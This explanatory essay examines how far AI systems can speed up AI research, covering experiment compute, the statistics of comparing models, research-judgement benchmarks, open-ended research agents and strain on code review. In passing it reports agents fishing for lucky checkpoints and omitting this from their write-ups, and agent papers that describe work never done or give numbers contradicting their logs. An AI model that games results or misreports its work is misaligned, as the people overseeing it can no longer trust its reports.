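There is strong historical evidence that AI experiments become faster to run if they stay the same size. The time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level has fallen 700-fold since 2019, so a laboratory that once needed a week for such an experiment could now finish it in less than 15 minutes on the same hardware.

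But experiments grew too. At the historical growth rate of four- to fivefold a year, a frontier run in 2026 would use more than 10,000 times as much compute as one in 2019, and an experiment at 1 percent of frontier scale would have grown by the same factor. Laboratories used much of their gains from better algorithms and chips to build more capable models, and frontier training runs became longer.

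Small experiments may also benefit less from new algorithms than large ones do. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach's estimates that pretraining efficiency has improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. If these estimates are right, the compute needed to reach a given performance has fallen more slowly for the small experiments that laboratories use to save compute than for the final runs they are meant to predict.

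People made most of these improvements. AI's measured contribution ranges from a 1 percent saving in Gemini's training time to a 52-fold speed-up in Anthropic's test, depending largely on how well people had already optimised the code. In METR's NanoGPT study, the agents' gains nearly level off after a few thousand dollars, which Cunningham and colleagues take as a sign that spending more on running agents currently adds little to this feedback loop.

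Using less computation does not always save time. If a method lets a model learn from half as many examples, the training run can have half as many steps and finish in half the time. If the method instead halves the number of chips each step needs, the experiment may take as long as before, but the laboratory can run two at once. That helps when chips are scarce, but not when researchers need one result before they can choose the next experiment.

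If a laboratory's stock of chips stopped growing, its largest training runs could not keep growing as they have. Its experiments would then not have to keep up with ever larger final runs, and the laboratory could use better algorithms to reduce the compute each experiment needs. Whether these smaller experiments would be enough depends on how well they predict the results of large ones.

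## Judging results and choosing what to research

A laboratory with plenty of computing power still has to choose its experiments and judge the results. If it uses its own models to do AI research, it also has to judge whether each new model is a better researcher than the last. Engineers can check a faster kernel by timing it, but to compare models as researchers they have to have them do research.

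### How many projects a comparison takes

Suppose the present model succeeds in 50 percent of its research projects and its successor in 60 percent. That would be a valuable improvement, but luck could hide it, or produce the same gap between two equally good models. Statisticians often plan a test with 80 percent power, which means that it detects a real difference of the expected size four times out of five. They also set a significance level of 5 percent, so that two equally good models appear to differ only one time in twenty. Each model then has to complete about

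*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

projects, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates and 7.85 follows from the chosen power and significance. For 60 and 50 percent, *n* is 385, or 770 projects for the two models together.

| True success rates | How often graders are right | Projects per model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | Always | 91 |
| 60% and 50% | Always | 385 |
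| 55% and 50% | Always | About 1,560 |
| 60% and 50% | 77% of the time | About 1,340 |

The last row matters because people often disagree about research. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, looking for pairs on which researchers agree. Even so, it estimates that human researchers choose the same proposal as its answer key only 77 percent of the time. If people judged finished projects no more reliably than that, the two models would appear to succeed 55.4 and 50 percent of the time, and detecting this smaller gap would take far more projects.

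A laboratory can run all the projects at once and finish when the longest one does, but every project uses compute. Owen and Bye allowed each agent 3,000 GPU-hours. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, 770 projects of that size would cost about $5.8 million, which a leading laboratory can afford. If each project needed a $1 million training run, the comparison would cost $770 million.

Grading may take longer than the research. If an expert needs two days to assess each project, 770 projects take 1,540 working days, or about ten weeks for a team of thirty. That is probably longer than a round of reinforcement-learning post-training, so the laboratory could finish training the next model before it finishes judging the current one.

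The laboratory can also compare the two models using fewer projects. It can give both models the same projects, so that differences in difficulty matter less, and record how good each result was instead of only whether the project succeeded. It can also accept a higher risk of choosing the wrong model. With 50 projects per model, the better model would still come out ahead about five times in six. A single project is too few to judge by. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent once beat the solution from a highly rated conference paper, but agents could not do this reliably.

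### Short tests and what they miss

Short tests with automatic scores avoid most of this expense, but a laboratory that chooses models by their scores will partly be choosing lucky ones. Suppose it trains ten models, each with a true success rate of 50 percent, and tests each one on 50 tasks. The highest scorer will typically reach about 61 percent by luck alone.

Agents can exploit luck in the same way. When Owen and Bye asked agents to invent a training method, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made little progress and began repeating nearly identical training runs. Fable described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own, so people had to check every result.

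A larger test reduces the role of luck but does not help if it measures the wrong thing. A model trained on short coding tasks may improve at them without getting better at choosing what to study. The more a laboratory optimises for the score, the less it can learn from the score about abilities the test leaves out.

Anthropic ran into a related problem in its experiment on using a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Claude agents closed 97 percent of the performance gap, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another, using about $18,000 of compute.

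However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents' success is good evidence that they can search for a solution when each attempt gets a quick score. A laboratory would still have needed a slower test on large models to learn that the solution was less useful than its score suggested.

### Choosing the next step

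Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement on smaller decisions. It looked through sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. Claude models saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then decided whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice.

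The best model of November 2025, Opus 4.5, beat the researcher in 51 percent of the 129 cases. In April 2026, Mythos Preview did so in 64 percent, or about 17 more cases.

Every case in this test was one in which the researcher had chosen badly, so these percentages do not mean that the models have better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. A model that won 64 percent of the cases with poor moves and 20 percent of those with strong moves would beat the researcher overall only if more than two-thirds of the researcher's moves were poor.

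The improvement between models is more informative than either percentage, since the models were tested on the same moments. But nobody carried out the suggested steps, so the judge had to guess how they would have turned out.

### Designing experiments for a set problem

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models and people by running the experiments they proposed. It used eight open-ended tasks in AI research, including selecting pretraining data and fine-tuning models, and recruited 24 experts, with at least two for each task. The person or model being tested described each experiment in words, and a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the code, ran it on a single chip and reported the result. People and models used the same agent, so programming skill did not affect the comparison.

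Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing. A model that took 20 hours to match a result the best expert reached in 40 counted as twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about one-thirtieth of the cost. The interval is wide mainly because efficiency varied greatly between tasks, so repeating the same eight tasks would not narrow it much.

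The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. This is probably because late improvements use a lot of compute. If an expert spends the last 20 hours on a small gain, a model that does only slightly better may reach the same result in half the time.

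Better judgement can therefore partly make up for a shortage of experiment compute. More thinking may help too. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it became about 1.4 times as efficient but cost 53 percent more, though the efficiency gain could have been due to chance.

Researchers can also avoid running an experiment by predicting its result. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the study. The best models have closed about half the gap between guessing that the previous score will repeat and making the most accurate prediction that random variation allows. At the current rate, models would close 90 percent of the gap around October 2030.

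All eight tasks came with a quick, reliable score, which real research problems often lack. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score from the models on four of the tasks, and Opus 5.0 became about half as efficient. Four tasks are too few to establish the size of that effect, and the experts used for comparison could see their scores.

Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from noise. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

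Jaffe and Sherburn looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was new to the published literature. The experts' submissions had none either, so these tasks cannot show whether people are more inventive than the models. The tasks also do not test choosing a problem to work on, which is a central part of research judgement.

### Open-ended projects

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a group based mainly at Princeton University gave agents much less guidance. The group took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when a model's input data has changed. Claude Opus 4.8, running in a scaffold called OpenClaw, had six days to answer each question and write a paper. The agent could spend $3,000 on model usage and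 had separate credits for GPUs.

The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results. Ordinary peer review would have been less reliable. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice assigned the same papers to two review committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

The graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done nearly all the engineering, including fixing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments. The graders found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own. But the agents dropped those ideas after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. In the project on personas, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

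The agents did not recover from these early choices. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious faults in the drafts, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on changing data with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. This agent used better data and spent its whole budget within about two days, but its experiments were again too small and it made no original contribution.

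Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the results. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol are no longer the best models, and the team could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

Still, Opus 4.8 was 84% as efficient as the best experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's test, a difference that could be due to chance. The same model could match experts at designing experiments for a set problem and still fail badly at managing a whole project, so Opus 5.5's higher efficiency is weak evidence that it could manage one.

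Later tests of newer models also found serious weaknesses. In October, Owen and Bye reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, trying to match the human-designed training method SDPO, achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, or 15 percent after they adjusted for slower training. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper during training and still fell short, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

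*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) tested nine agents on open problems in physics, chemistry and other sciences. Scientists specified what a good follow-up paper would have to do, and none of the agents' 135 papers met all of their conditions. 114 of the papers also failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind in their runs, so the problem may depend on the task or the scaffold.

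### When people cannot keep up with the work

People have to check what agents produce, and agents can produce more than people have time to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed, and the company reached it ten months later.

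By then the total number of changes had risen 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them had risen only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. Automated reviewers covered 84 percent of changes, up from about 19 percent. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring, but that share includes only mistakes that somebody noticed.

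Software developers disagree about whether people should review AI-written code at all. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes one company's agent instructions, which forbid human review. Other developers insist that people must remain responsible for every change. The survey warns that the growing review load can tire reviewers, who may then check code superficially or not at all.

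Much of the extra code also never becomes a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. With all the latest kinds of AI tools, developers made 180 percent more commits (saved sets of code changes), worked on 50 percent more projects and released 30 percent more software. The number of new apps in four app marketplaces rose moderately, but total use of new apps did not increase.

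Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and later human effort is about 0.25, which makes them strong complements. If the two had equal weight in a single stage of production, unlimited AI output would raise that stage's output by only 26 percent.

AI research may lose less of the gain, because a laboratory can learn from an experiment without releasing its code. But it still has to decide whether to believe the result. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the Princeton study, reports that the team spent more than a hundred hours analysing the logs of its few runs.

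Anthropic has found that human code review has become a bottleneck, and that its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue. It uses Claude to check proposed code changes. A retrospective test suggested that these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai before they reached users.

Automated checking can go beyond code. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 936 agents wrote studies and reviewed one another's work. The agents reliably found mistakes when they ran the code, but produced few new ideas. Agents like these could do much of the work of checking whether results are correct, but people would still have to decide which results were important enough to build on.

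### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert expects such friction to keep AI progress closer to linear than explosive. In Interconnects, he calls this "lossy self-improvement", in which models become central to building their successors, but adding agents and compute leads to more repetition and waste.

Similar agents tend to try similar solutions, which wastes effort. More effort is wasted because agents are hard to direct. A researcher may be able to use three or four agents well, but few people could use 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could come up with 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Lambert thinks AI systems that direct other agents will have the same problem. People will also keep control of the largest research budgets, though Lambert considers this a smaller obstacle.

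Anthropic answers doubts about AI judgement by arguing that most progress comes from incremental work, and that Claude already does this work well. Even if Claude never learned to choose good research directions, people could focus on that and leave the rest to Claude. Anthropic estimates that choosing directions is a single-digit percentage of the work.

If the figure is 5 percent, a researcher who did nothing else could direct 20 times as many projects as before, without any new ability to choose problems. But 20 times is also the most this division of work allows, as in Amdahl's law, and the researcher would reach it only if choosing the twentieth project took no longer than choosing the first. Lambert's argument suggests it would take longer, because good tasks become harder to find as the number of agents grows.

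To go beyond that limit, AI would also have to choose research directions. Anthropic thinks this may be another skill that models lack at first and later learn, as they learned to explain jokes. Little direct evidence exists so far, and some of it comes from another field. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI research plans with published work by a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.
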